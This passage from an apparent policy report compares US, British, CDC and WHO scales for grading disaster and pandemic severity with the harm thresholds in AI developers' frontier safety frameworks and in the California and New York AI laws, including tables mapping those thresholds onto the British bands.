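Most of these measures are plain numbers instead of bands, so they avoid the British scale's problem of an open-ended top level. But simple counts hide some differences in severity. Someone who has influenza for a week counts the same as someone disabled for life by a chemical leak, and a family that spends two nights in a hotel counts the same as one that never returns home. There is also no separate dimension for essential services, so a long power cut shows up only through its effects on the other dimensions, such as deaths and costs.

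For each of the five numerical dimensions, the department gave a low, a best and a high estimate. For the environment, experts from the Environmental Protection Agency chose a best and a second-best rating. The low and high estimates for natural hazards came mostly from the mildest and worst events on record. For terrorism, they came from the 5th and 95th percentiles of earlier government models. The ranges could be very wide. On the distress index, the low estimate for earthquakes was 90, the best was 27,000 and the high was 1.4 million.

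The department aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten. This was usually enough for its purpose because the hazards differed from one another by much more than that. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that even mature risk assessments often have uncertainties of a factor of 3 to 10 or more.

Such estimates are less useful for deciding whether a scenario crosses a fixed threshold. If a best estimate of $500 million is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the true loss could be anything from $50 million to $5 billion. An AI developer with a billion-dollar threshold could not tell from this estimate whether the scenario crossed it.

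### Money and deaths

The department's economic estimates cover only direct losses: physical destruction, decontamination and disposal, medical costs, interrupted business and the spending lost when people die. They leave out indirect losses, such as those of a damaged factory's suppliers, and induced losses, which arise when affected households have less to spend or when people avoid flying after an attack on an aircraft.

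The department admitted that these other losses are often larger than the direct ones. It excluded them because it had little time and experts had not agreed on a method to calculate them. Excluding them can leave most of a disaster's harm uncounted. The National Research Council cites an ice storm that hit eastern Canada in 1998. Its direct economic damage was moderate, but the resulting blackout had catastrophic indirect effects on the economy and society, and some transport, electricity and water services stopped for weeks.

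Indirect losses are likely to matter for cyberattacks as well, because many firms can depend on one software or network provider. The 2011 thresholds specify direct losses for floods and earthquakes but mention only "economic losses" for cyberattacks. Two assessors who agree about every effect of an attack could therefore disagree about whether its losses reached $1 billion.

Each death adds a little to the economic figure because the victim's spending is lost, but the department added nothing for the value of the life itself. It reported deaths separately, so readers can see how many people an event would kill without having to accept a monetary value for each life.

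### The distress index

Psychological distress was harder to measure than deaths or money. The department consulted researchers who study how disasters affect mental health. They advised it to estimate how many people would have distress serious enough to impair their daily lives, and proposed this formula:

people with significant distress = familiarity factor × (5 × deaths + injuries and illnesses + ½ × people displaced)

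The formula counts five distressed people for each death, one for each injury or illness, and one for every two people who have to leave home. These weights reflect research findings that losing a loved one is the most severe of the three experiences, followed by injury and then displacement. The familiarity factor runs from 1.0 for familiar events, such as floods, to 1.3 for unfamiliar or dreaded ones, such as chemical attacks.

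Suppose that a chemical attack kills 200 people, injures 3,000 and forces 10,000 from their homes for several days. Its score is:

1.3 × (5 × 200 + 3,000 + ½ × 10,000) = 1.3 × 9,000 = 11,700

The researchers suggested treating scores below 50,000 as low, scores from 50,000 to 1 million as moderate and anything higher as high. This attack rates as low, which seems wrong for a chemical attack on a city. It rates low because the formula starts from the people an event kills, injures or displaces. The formula accounts for wider fear only through the familiarity factor, which adds at most 30%.

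The index also gives a score of zero to a dirty bomb attack that injures and displaces nobody, even though the department set no minimum level of harm for counting such attacks because of their possible psychological effect.

At the other extreme, pandemic influenza has a best estimate of 78 million, about a quarter of the US population at the time. In the scenario, 25% of the population falls ill, so nearly all of the score must come from counting each person with influenza as one person in significant distress.

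The researchers urged "extreme caution" in using the results. They had no time to test the weights or the form of the equation. The index also leaves out financial losses and how long distress lasts. About four in five people with significant distress after a disaster recover, so roughly 2,300 of the 11,700 distressed people in the hypothetical attack would have lasting problems. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* adds that experts greatly overestimated how many New Yorkers would suffer lasting distress after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

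### Why the department did not combine the scores

The department's public summary says that combining the kinds of harm into one measure was infeasible. The longer account adds a different reason, which is that weighting the kinds of harm is a value judgement that can vary with the decision and the person making it. For instance, someone planning hospital capacity will care most about injuries, and someone planning shelters about displacement.

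The National Research Council had argued the year before, on more technical grounds, against an integrated analysis, which puts every risk on a common metric. It called this "not a practical goal" for risks as different as terrorism and natural disasters, and warned that the result would probably be inaccurate or misleading. A comparative analysis, by contrast, sets risks side by side and keeps their measures separate. A single number would have hidden the fact that the department had good models for natural hazards but that nobody had adequately tested its methods for other risks.

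Better models could eventually overcome the technical argument against a single score, but they would not determine how many destroyed homes are as bad as one death. An AI developer that wants one severity score for all kinds of misuse would need estimates of similar quality for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and would have to defend how it weighs different harms to people who might weigh them differently.

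The National Research Council also objected to the common practice of calculating terrorism risk by multiplying the threat, the target's vulnerability and the consequences. Simple multiplication treats the three as independent, but attackers adapt. If one target becomes better protected, they may choose another, which changes the threat and the consequences together. The same objection applies to AI misuse models that multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per attack. If AI raises the chance of success, attackers may also try more often or choose larger targets.

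Keeping the dimensions separate showed contrasts that an average would have hidden. Among natural hazards and accidents, pandemic influenza had a higher expected death toll than the combined total for all other events with estimates, but it displaced nobody. Hurricanes caused the highest direct economic losses and displaced the most people, but killed far fewer than influenza.

The department still wanted to identify the events with the highest overall risk, so it looked for those that scored high on most of the dimensions and picked out pandemic influenza and hurricanes. This was in effect a simple rule for combining the scores, and the department acknowledged that it treats every kind of harm as equally important. The rule also counts some harm twice, because deaths, injuries and displacement each have their own dimension and also determine the distress index. An event with very many deaths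 is therefore likely to score high on at least two dimensions.

The National Research Council was more optimistic about using a single risk model to choose between ways of reducing risk. An investment in resilience, for example, might reduce the harm from both terrorism and natural disasters. Similarly, an AI developer might find it easier to compare how much harm two safeguards would prevent than to rank every possible misuse of its model.

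### What came after the 2015 update

In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security asked the research organisation RAND to design a new assessment for its strategic planning. Congress's auditors had complained that the department documented its earlier work too poorly for others to check or repeat it. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) sets out a method for comparing 28 threats and hazards.

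Their list includes chronic risks, such as human trafficking, counterfeit goods and the international drug trade. To compare these with disasters, they reported deaths, injuries and economic damage both as a yearly average and as the total for a single episode in a reasonable worst case.

Suppose a contaminated drug supply kills 20,000 people a year but never more than 20 in one incident, while an engineered pathogen has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing two million. The pathogen averages 2,000 deaths a year, a tenth of the drugs' toll, but its worst incident is 100,000 times as deadly. Comparing the two by only the annual average or only the worst incident would be misleading. Reporting both would suit AI misuse, which ranges from constant fraud to attacks that may never happen.

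Willis and colleagues also changed the dimensions. They dropped displacement and replaced the distress index with a rating of low, medium or high for lost confidence in health, safety and security. They added similar ratings for disruption to critical infrastructure and to the essential functions of government. The infrastructure rating depends on how many customers lose service and for how long. They left the value of life out of the economic figures because they counted deaths separately.

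Like the 2011 assessment, this one describes each kind of harm separately. The approach behind it distinguishes three reasons people disagree about which risks matter most: they may define a risk differently, know different facts about it, or care about different things. A shared description of each risk can reduce the first two kinds of disagreement. The third is legitimate, and officials should discuss it openly when they set priorities. A single score would build one set of values into the assessment before that discussion began.

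The method still depends heavily on judgement. Analysts had to turn published research into rough estimates and ratings, and Willis and colleagues accept that another group using the same process might reach different decisions. The department's responsibilities also shaped the list. The list left out cyberattacks that steal data from private companies, partly because the department's role in dealing with them was unclear. Outsiders cannot check the individual assessments because RAND put them in a volume that is not public.

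In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the creation of a National Risk Register. His order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025), made his national security adviser responsible for the register and set a deadline of 240 days, which fell on 13 November 2025. It also listed the 2011 directive behind the Strategic National Risk Assessment among the policies to review and possibly change.

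The order also called for a new resilience strategy. According to the National Association of Counties' summary, *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, this strategy replaces the traditional "all-hazards" approach, in which governments prepare for many kinds of emergency together. The 2011 assessment concluded that the country needed an all-hazards approach, so a register designed under the new policy may well use different thresholds and measure different kinds of harm.

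## How do pandemic frameworks grade severity before the death toll is known?

The Department of Homeland Security estimated deaths from pandemic influenza in advance, using an imagined outbreak. In a real outbreak, health officials have to grade severity within days, because measures such as closing schools work best early. Most of the people who will fall ill have not caught the disease at that point, so officials look for early evidence of how easily it spreads and how badly it harms those who catch it. Anyone writing a threat model for AI misuse also has to grade harm that has not happened yet, usually with less evidence.

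### Grading on one ratio

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced a Pandemic Severity Index in its *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007), which advised communities on slowing an influenza pandemic before a vaccine was ready. Officials modelled its five categories on those for hurricanes. The category depended on the case-fatality ratio, the share of people with the disease who die of it. CIDRAP News' *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* (2007) gives the cut-offs:

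| Category | Case-fatality ratio | Projected US deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | under 90,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 90,000 to 450,000 |
| 3 | 0.5% to 1% | 450,000 to 900,000 |
| 4 | 1% to 2% | 900,000 to 1.8 million |
| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more |

The projections assume that 30% of about 300 million people fall ill and that nobody does anything to slow the spread. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 belonged in Category 2, and the 1918 pandemic in Category 5.

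The CDC tied its advice to the category. For a Category 1 pandemic, it generally recommended only that sick people stay at home. For Categories 4 and 5, it told communities to plan for every measure on its list, including closing schools for up to 12 weeks.

The CDC graded severity by the case-fatality ratio alone, although it knew that other features of a pandemic mattered, such as the illness rate and the ages of the people who died. It chose the ratio because it expected to have that figure early, from small clusters of cases, and doubted that it would have most of the others. Lethality also varies more than spread. A Category 5 disease is at least 20 times as lethal as a Category 1 disease, while raising the illness rate from 20% to 35% would less than double the deaths. But the guidance warned that officials might know very little about cases and deaths when a pandemic began.

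### What went wrong in 2009

That warning proved correct two years later, when a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and California. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (Qualls, Levitt and colleagues, 2017) describes the US response. By 1 May 2009 the CDC had reports of 141 confirmed US cases and one death, and Mexico was reporting deaths among healthy young adults. The CDC advised communities with confirmed cases to consider closing schools. Four days later, with 403 confirmed cases and low rates of death and hospital admission, it announced that schools did not need to close. Some health departments had trouble explaining the change to communities that had already closed their schools or were about to.

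One death in 141 cases is a ratio of 0.7%, which would be Category 3, though one death is too few for a reliable ratio. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) reports that even the larger number of cases confirmed in the first few weeks gave a ratio of 0.3%, about ten times the later estimate. A ratio of 0.3% would have put the pandemic in Category 2, with a projected toll of about 270,000 Americans. The later estimate put it in Category 1, and it killed about 12,500.

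The early ratio was too high because most people with mild influenza never take a test. If 10,000 people fall ill and three die, the true ratio is 0.03%. But if doctors test only the 1,000 sickest, including the three who die, the ratio among confirmed cases is 0.3%. An early count can also make the ratio too low, because it misses people who die weeks after falling ill. Reed and colleagues think that for influenza the missing mild cases usually matter more.

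Even an accurate case-fatality ratio would have left out much of the harm. A disease that kills 0.05% of its patients is in Category 1, but it could still overwhelm hospitals and keep many people off work if a third of the country caught it in the same month. A single ratio also hides differences between groups, such as the unusual severity of the 2009 virus in children and young adults. Qualls and colleagues conclude that the index had "limited usefulness" early in a pandemic.

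### Two scores instead of one

Reed and colleagues at the CDC proposed grading a pandemic by how easily the disease spreads (transmissibility) and how ill it makes the people who catch it (clinical severity). The CDC replaced its earlier index with their method, which it called the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework. CDC's *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)* still describes it as the tool for a new influenza virus that is spreading steadily between people.

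To build the scales, the team collected published data on influenza seasons and pandemics from 1918 onwards. They looked for measures that officials could obtain early and that varied enough between outbreaks to be worth grading. They then divided each measure's historical range into levels.

The assessment has two stages. In the first, while data are poor, assessors rate each dimension as either "low-moderate" or "moderate-high". Transmissibility is moderate-high if, for example, more than 20% of a patient's household later falls ill. Severity is moderate-high if the upper estimate of the case-fatality ratio is above 1%, or if more than 10% of patients may need hospital care. Assessors can also use genetic markers and animal experiments, which may be available before many people are ill.

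The two levels on each dimension make four quadrants, which call for different responses:

| | Lower severity | Higher severity |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher transmissibility** | B: slow the spread and prepare for absences from school and work | D: treat all sick people early and reduce the spread |
| **Lower transmissibility** | A: similar to an ordinary influenza season | C: treat all sick people early and reduce the spread |

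Reed and colleagues corrected for the bias they had seen in 2009 by setting the first-stage cut-off for the case-fatality ratio at 1%, ten times the midpoint of the later scale. The early figure of 0.3% and the later one of about 0.02% both fall below that cut-off and count as lower severity, so better data would not have changed the first assessment. But 2009 isn't an independent test of the cut-off, because they chose it with that year in mind.

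In the second stage, once data improve, assessors score transmissibility from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 7. These are some of the cut-offs, where R₀ is the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune:

| Score | Attack rate in the community | R₀ | Case-fatality ratio | Share of patients in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 10% | up to 1.1 | under 0.02% | under 0.5% |
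| 2 | 11–15% | 1.2–1.3 | 0.02–0.05% | 0.5–0.8% |
| 3 | 16–20% | 1.4–1.5 | 0.05–0.1% | 0.8–1.5% |
| 4 | 21–24% | 1.6–1.7 | 0.1–0.25% | 1.5–3% |
| 5 | 25% or more | 1.8 or more | 0.25–0.5% | 3–5% |
| 6 | – | – | 0.5–1% | 5–7% |
| 7 | – | – | over 1% | over 7% |

When several measures are available for a dimension, they are combined by taking their median. The two dimensions remain separate coordinates on a chart.

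The 2009 pandemic scored 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity. For transmissibility, about 20% of Americans fell ill, R₀ was 1.4, and 13% of patients' household members caught the disease, all of which score 3. For severity, the case-fatality ratio of 0.02% is on the border between 1 and 2, but the number of deaths was 4.7% of the number of hospital admissions, which scores 2. Using several measures makes the result less sensitive to one borderline figure.

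CDC's *HHS Pandemic Planning Scenarios* places the 1918 pandemic at the maximum for both severity and transmissibility, and the 1968 pandemic at 3 for severity and 4 for transmissibility. It places the 2009 pandemic within the range of ordinary influenza seasons.

### From scores to deaths

The two dimensions are useful together because they give an estimate of total deaths:

expected deaths = population × attack rate × case-fatality ratio

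With the 2010 US population and the figures for 2009, this is:

308,745,538 × 20% × 0.02% ≈ 12,350

*Estimating the burden of 2009 pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* (2011) gives the official estimate of 12,469 deaths, with a range from 8,868 to 18,306. The researchers started with the number of laboratory-confirmed hospital cases in a sample of areas, scaled it up to the whole country, and corrected for underreporting. The close match shows that the figures are consistent, but it doesn't test the method, because Reed and colleagues took their attack rate from the same research.

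A very different disease could cause the same number of deaths. If only 2% of Americans fell ill but 0.2% of them died, the country would again have about 12,350 deaths, with about 6 million people ill instead of 62 million. This disease would disrupt schools and workplaces much less, but each patient would be about ten times as likely to die. An impact scale based on total deaths would put both diseases in the same band.

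Going up one level of severity multiplies the case-fatality ratio by 2 to 2.5 at most of the cut-offs, while going up one level of transmissibility raises the attack rate by at most half. Adding the two scores together would therefore give too much weight to transmissibility, at least for someone who cares mainly about deaths.

Each pair of scores also covers a range of death tolls. At severity 2 and transmissibility 3, the formula gives about 10,000 to 31,000 deaths in a population of this size. Like the catastrophic level on the British scale, the top scores have no upper limit.

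Assessors can also score age groups separately. For the 2009 pandemic, Reed and colleagues gave under-18s a 5 for transmissibility and a 1 for severity, while over-65s got a 2 and a 4. The overall scores hide this contrast, but the severity score for older people is doubtful. With roughly 40 million Americans over 65, an attack rate of 15% and a case-fatality ratio of 0.18% would mean nearly 11,000 deaths in that group. In the official estimate, only 13% of the deaths, about 1,600, were among people aged 65 or over. That implies a ratio of about 0.03% and a severity score of 2. The discrepancy probably arose because Reed and colleagues took the fatality ratio from studies of the pandemic's first few months and the attack rate from a study of the whole year. Scores based on mixed sources need this simple check against estimated deaths.

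### The World Health Organization's assessment

Countries had no common way of grading severity in 2009, which made it hard to compare their situations as the pandemic developed. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA) in 2017 to fix this. The latest version is the second edition, from 2024.

The first edition had three dimensions, which WHO calls indicators: transmissibility, seriousness of disease, and impact. Impact covered deaths in the population and the burden on hospitals. WHO's *Frequently asked questions on PISA* now lists four, because the second edition separates illness and deaths from the strain on healthcare capacity. The separation makes sense because equally serious disease can strain one city's hospitals much more than another's, as when two cities each have 500 patients who need intensive care but one has 1,000 beds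 and the other has 200.

WHO's levels are relative, unlike the fixed cut-offs of Reed and colleagues. Each country compares current figures with its own past data and describes the result in words, such as low, moderate or high. Pung and Lee (2020), in *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework*, explain how Singapore did this under the first edition. For transmissibility and seriousness, officials ranked each week's figures against the previous two years. An average rank below the 70th percentile was low, and one above the 90th was high. They also assigned a confidence level, which increased with the result's distance from a cut-off.

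To measure impact, Pung and Lee counted the influenza patients who entered intensive care or died each week. A count of six triggered a high alert. This happened 19 times between 2011 and 2017, but only four of the alerts came before a sustained period of high activity. An earlier, moderate alert preceded all four of those periods, so the system missed none of them, but it raised many false alarms. They also point out that the number of beds limits how many patients can enter intensive care. A measure based on admissions can therefore stop rising when hospitals run out of room.

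WHO asks countries to use the assessment in ordinary influenza seasons as well as pandemics, so that staff know how it works before an emergency.

### How early gradings of Covid-19 turned out

Covid-19 was the first big test of the American framework, though on a different virus. Freitas, Napimoga and Donalisio (2020), in *Assessing the severity of COVID-19*, applied it to data from China up to February 2020. Transmissibility scored 5. Most of the severity measures scored 6 or 7, although a few, such as the fatality ratio among health workers, scored as low as 4. They concluded that the pandemic was comparable to severe ones such as that of 1918.

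The underlying fatality ratios were very unstable. Of Chinese patients from before the end of December 2019, 14.4% had died, compared with only 0.8% of those from February. The early figure was probably too high because doctors first found the sickest patients, and the later one too low because some patients were still in hospital. Yet this eighteenfold fall moved the score only from 7 to 6. The broad top level made the score steadier than the data but hid most of the change. On the cruder first-stage scale, the same fall would have crossed or come very close to the 1% cut-off, since the upper estimate for February was 1.0%.

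The initiative Prevent Epidemics (2020) used the same chart with data up to 9 March and graded age groups separately. It expected a mild pandemic for children and a severe one for people over 60. It declined to predict whether the pandemic would be moderate or worse for healthy adults between those ages.

Ireland's first wave, from March to June 2020, fitted this closely. Domegan, Garvey and colleagues (2021), in *Establishing a COVID‐19 pandemic severity assessment surveillance system in Ireland*, report no deaths among children under 15. The case-fatality ratio was 0.5% for people aged 15 to 64 and 21.7% for those 65 or over, although limited testing probably inflated both figures. Excess deaths reached the highest level Ireland had ever reported.

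The comparison with 1918 holds up less well. Countries had reported more than six million Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2022. Prevent Epidemics puts the toll at about 1.1 million for the 1957 pandemic and up to 50 million for 1918, when the world had about a quarter of today's population. By these figures, Covid-19 was much deadlier than the 1957 pandemic but far less deadly than the 1918 one. However, reported deaths understate the true number, and lockdowns and vaccines prevented many more. An early grade that leads governments to act will often look too high afterwards, so a lower death toll does not prove the grade wrong.

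Ireland used WHO's assessment, but its officials had no historical data on Covid-19, so they set most of their thresholds from influenza data. They also added a "super-extraordinary" level above the top one to compare the peaks of different waves. Researchers elsewhere used many other measures. *Identification of methodological issues regarding direct impact indicators of COVID-19*, a review of papers from January 2020 to June 2021, found 233 different indicators in 67 articles.

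### Separating reach from harm per victim

Like the pandemic chart, a misuse threat model could separate reach, the number of people or organisations an attack affects, from harm per victim. Suppose an AI-assisted scam takes £50 from each of two million people, while a series of AI-assisted break-ins costs 20 firms £5 million each. Both cost £100 million and fall in the same British cost band. But a developer might limit the scam by looking for accounts that produce huge numbers of similar messages, which would do little to stop 20 carefully planned break-ins.

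Separating reach from loss per victim also helps show what the AI system added to the harm. A model that translates scam messages into 30 languages increases their reach without changing the loss per victim. One that helps an intruder find and destroy a firm's backups increases the loss to that firm but adds no victims. A similar distinction applies to biological threats. In *Updated Preparedness and Response Framework for Influenza Pandemics*, Holloway, Rasmussen and colleagues contrast the H7N9 virus, which killed many of its patients but at that time had not spread beyond one country, with the 2009 H1N1 virus, which spread around the world. Testing whether a model could help make a pathogen deadlier may reveal little about whether it could help make one spread.

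Multiplying reach by harm per victim gives a rough total, but the two can affect each other. When hospitals fill up, a larger share of patients may die. When hundreds of firms lose their files in the same week, they compete for the same specialists to restore them, and each firm stays offline longer. WHO measures strain on health services separately. A threat model could account for this effect in a similar way, by grading the burden on responders, such as emergency doctors or incident-response companies, alongside the direct harm.

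### Starting with coarse levels

AI developers could also copy the two stages. Before detailed testing, an assessor might ask only whether an attack could reach more than 10,000 people and whether it would kill more than 1% of them. These cut-offs are invented, but two yes-or-no answers would be enough to sort scenarios into four groups and decide which to study first. Assessors could use a finer scale, such as 1 to 7, once they had better evidence, since scoring that finely at the start would mostly produce false precision.

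Unlike AI developers, Reed and colleagues knew which way early data tend to err and had measured the size of the error in 2009, so they could move the cut-off to compensate. Early evidence about an AI model can err either way. A test without active defenders may exaggerate the danger, while a test that doesn't draw out the model's full abilities will understate it. Nobody has established a standard correction for either error.

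In 2009 the number of confirmed US cases nearly tripled in four days, and the CDC changed its advice at once. An AI developer may have no comparable stream of cases, especially for rare attacks. Some of its decisions also cannot be reversed the way a school closure can. Once it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot take them back. A coarse grade is therefore a better basis for temporary restrictions than for an irreversible release.

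WHO's practice of grading ordinary influenza seasons is probably the easiest idea to adopt. Developers could score small incidents of misuse on the same scale they intend to use for catastrophes. They would learn where assessors disagree and start to build the historical record that Ireland lacked for Covid-19.

### Where the frameworks stop

Both frameworks grade a disease that is already spreading. A misuse threat model, like the UK register's pandemic entry, has to grade an event that may never happen. The CDC has a separate tool, the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, for viruses that do not yet spread efficiently between people. Holloway and colleagues explain that it separately assesses how likely a virus is to gain that ability and how much harm the virus would then do. This is closer to what a misuse threat model needs, although the CDC's assessors have a real virus to study.

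The scales are based on the range of past influenza outbreaks, so the highest transmissibility score begins at an attack rate of 25% and the highest severity score at a case-fatality ratio of 1%. Those limits may suit the next influenza pandemic, but the scales would distinguish poorly between the engineered pathogens that most worry AI developers, because many of them would get the highest score on both. Anyone borrowing the scales would need to add levels at the top, as the Irish officials did.

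Neither framework measures economic loss or the cost of the response. Reed and colleagues mention absence from work as one of a pandemic's effects but do not score its cost. Qualls and colleagues cite a US task force that could not determine whether the benefits of closing schools in advance justified the costs in a mild or moderate pandemic, and knowing the severity scores would not have answered that question.

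The chart also leaves out deliberate release, since all the data come from natural outbreaks. If someone released a pathogen in five cities at once, the resulting clusters could look like very fast transmission, and early estimates of R₀ might be too high. An attacker could also release it again after the first wave had died down. Officials would then have to judge how many more attacks to expect, which the chart doesn't cover.

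## Where do today's AI harm thresholds fall on the national scales?

Pandemic frameworks grade severity in several steps, whereas AI developers and lawmakers mostly use a single threshold. Where they give figures for deaths and money, a reader can compare those figures with the British bands.

### What developers count as severe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for tracking AI capabilities that create new risks of "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

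The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, used almost the same figures, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in July, includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and rules for reporting on risk. In 2026 Anthropic also distinguished help with known chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage from help with novel ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19.

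The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes dangerous cyber capabilities as those that could add expected harm at "severe scale". That phrase alone isn't enough to place the harm in a British band. Governments use such wording too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency defines a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption. The forum itself describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, about a tenth of OpenAI's figure.

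### What the laws count as catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

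The incident must also be of a listed kind, and the conditions vary by type of misuse. Incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons count if the model gives expert-level help, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, the definition excludes an attack on a water company, however many people die, if a criminal group directs it and uses AI as an assistant.

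New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with agreed amendments modelled on California's law. If the amended act copies California's definition, the threshold for deaths or serious injuries drops to just over 50.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for both laws, but lawmakers chose much lower thresholds. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for deaths and 200 times for money. Different duties probably explain some of this gap. California mainly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, while OpenAI uses its definition to decide which capabilities need safeguards before release. Writing a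 report costs a company less than delaying a product, so lawmakers can require reports for smaller harms.

OpenAI has to work with both levels. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". The words "foreseeable and material" also appear in California's definition.

### The thresholds on the British bands

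At about $1.30 to the pound, $1 billion is roughly £770 million. The thresholds then fall in these bands:

| Threshold | People | Band for deaths | Money | Band for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | thousands | 5 (catastrophic) | hundreds of billions of dollars | 5 (catastrophic) |
| Anthropic, 2023 version | thousands | 5 (catastrophic) | hundreds of billions of dollars | 5 (catastrophic) |
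| Frontier Model Forum | "many people" | unclear | tens of billions of dollars | 5 (catastrophic) |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | "severe scale" | unclear | "severe scale" | unclear |
| California, SB 53 | more than 50 | 3 (moderate) | more than $1 billion | 3 (moderate) |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | 3 (moderate) | at least $1 billion | 3 (moderate) |

The thresholds that AI developers set for severe or catastrophic harm fall in the top band of the national scales, but those set in law fall two levels lower. A harm just large enough to count as catastrophic under California law would be rated moderate on the UK scale, the same rating as the cyberattack on data centres that the UK government added to its register in 2026.

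California's threshold can be lower still, because it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would cross it, but would rate level 2 ("limited") on the British casualty scale.

California and Britain also measure economic damage differently. California counts damage to or loss of property, whereas British officials include lost working hours. A software failure that stopped half the country's offices for a week might cost billions on the British measure but do little damage to property.

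The AI thresholds and the national scales also count harm over different areas. British scores mainly reflect harm inside the UK. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that limits for AI may need to cover harm anywhere, because the companies sell their services worldwide. An attack that killed 50 people in each of 40 countries would meet OpenAI's threshold with 2,000 deaths, but the toll in each country would be only moderate on the British scale. The table therefore assumes that all the harm happens in one country.

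### How much fits in the top band

The top band of the British scale has no upper limit, so any event that kills enough people in the UK to meet OpenAI's threshold scores 5 for deaths. The scale therefore cannot help OpenAI decide which of these events is worse. It is more useful to someone working with California's threshold, because harms above that threshold could be moderate, significant or catastrophic.

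The register's pandemic entry shows how severe an event in the top band can be. In the 2023 edition, the UK government estimated that a pandemic could cause up to 840,000 deaths if neither official measures nor changes in behaviour reduced its spread. The 2025 edition gives the same toll, with half the population ill and 1.34 million people in hospital. With about 34 million people ill, the case-fatality ratio would be roughly 2.5%, which would have put the disease in the highest category of the CDC's 2007 index.

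For 2026, the UK government again assumed that up to half the population would fall ill in a pandemic, and again rated it catastrophic. Six entries on the 2026 grid have that rating.

The four lower bands together cover death tolls from 1 to 1,000, a thousandfold range. The catastrophic band has to cover tolls from 1,001 to at least 840,000, a range almost as wide.

This probably matters little to the planners who use the register, because they can read the numbers of deaths and hospital patients in the pandemic scenario, and any event in the top band already calls for a full national response. It matters more to a developer who wants to use the score to decide how strong its safeguards should be.

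### Extending the scale

Continuing the British scales at their existing steps, a factor of five for deaths and of ten for money, gives:

| Level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | £10 billion to £100 billion |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | £100 billion to £1 trillion |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | £1 trillion to £10 trillion |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | £10 trillion to £100 trillion |
| 9 | 625,001–3.1 million | over £100 trillion |

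The pandemic's 840,000 deaths would belong at level 9, as would a million deaths, so the scale would need four more levels to separate either toll from an attack that killed 2,000. It would have to run to level 11 to cover every possible death toll in the UK, and to level 14 to cover the whole world.

Anthropic describes a weapon that could do "far more" damage than Covid-19. That disease caused more than six million reported deaths, which would be level 10. If damage means deaths, such a weapon would therefore be roughly at level 10 or above.

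The money scale reaches its realistic limit at a lower level. A loss equal to a year of British economic output, about £3 trillion, is only level 7. £100 trillion is roughly what the whole world produces in a year, so level 9 pairs a pandemic that the UK government considers plausible for one country with an economic loss that is close to impossible. Anyone who extends both scales has to stop the money scale earlier or give it smaller steps.

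On the longer scale, OpenAI's two figures would also fall at different levels, with 2,000 deaths at level 5 and $200 billion (about £150 billion) at level 6.

### Dividing the money by the deaths

OpenAI, California and New York all join people and money with "or", so either is enough to cross the threshold. Dividing the money by the number of people shows how high one figure is in relation to the other. Because a threshold is a lower limit, the fair comparison is with the point where each British band begins:

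| Pair | Calculation | Money per death |
|---|---|---|
| UK level 2 | £10 million ÷ 9 | £1.1 million |
| UK level 3 | £100 million ÷ 41 | £2.4 million |
| UK level 4 | £1 billion ÷ 201 | £5 million |
| UK level 5 | £10 billion ÷ 1,001 | £10 million |
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | $1 billion ÷ 100 | $10 million (£7.7 million) |
| California | $1 billion ÷ 50 | $20 million (£15 million) |
| OpenAI | $200 billion ÷ 2,000 | $100 million (£77 million) |

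The sum of money per death on the British scale roughly doubles at each level. The California and New York laws cover harms similar in size to those at British level 3, but California's sum per death is about six times the British one at that level, and New York's is about three times.

OpenAI's sum per death is five times California's, but its wording is loose. "Thousands" could mean anything from 2,000 to 9,000, and "hundreds of billions" could mean $200 billion to $900 billion, so the sum per death could be as low as $22 million or as high as $450 million.

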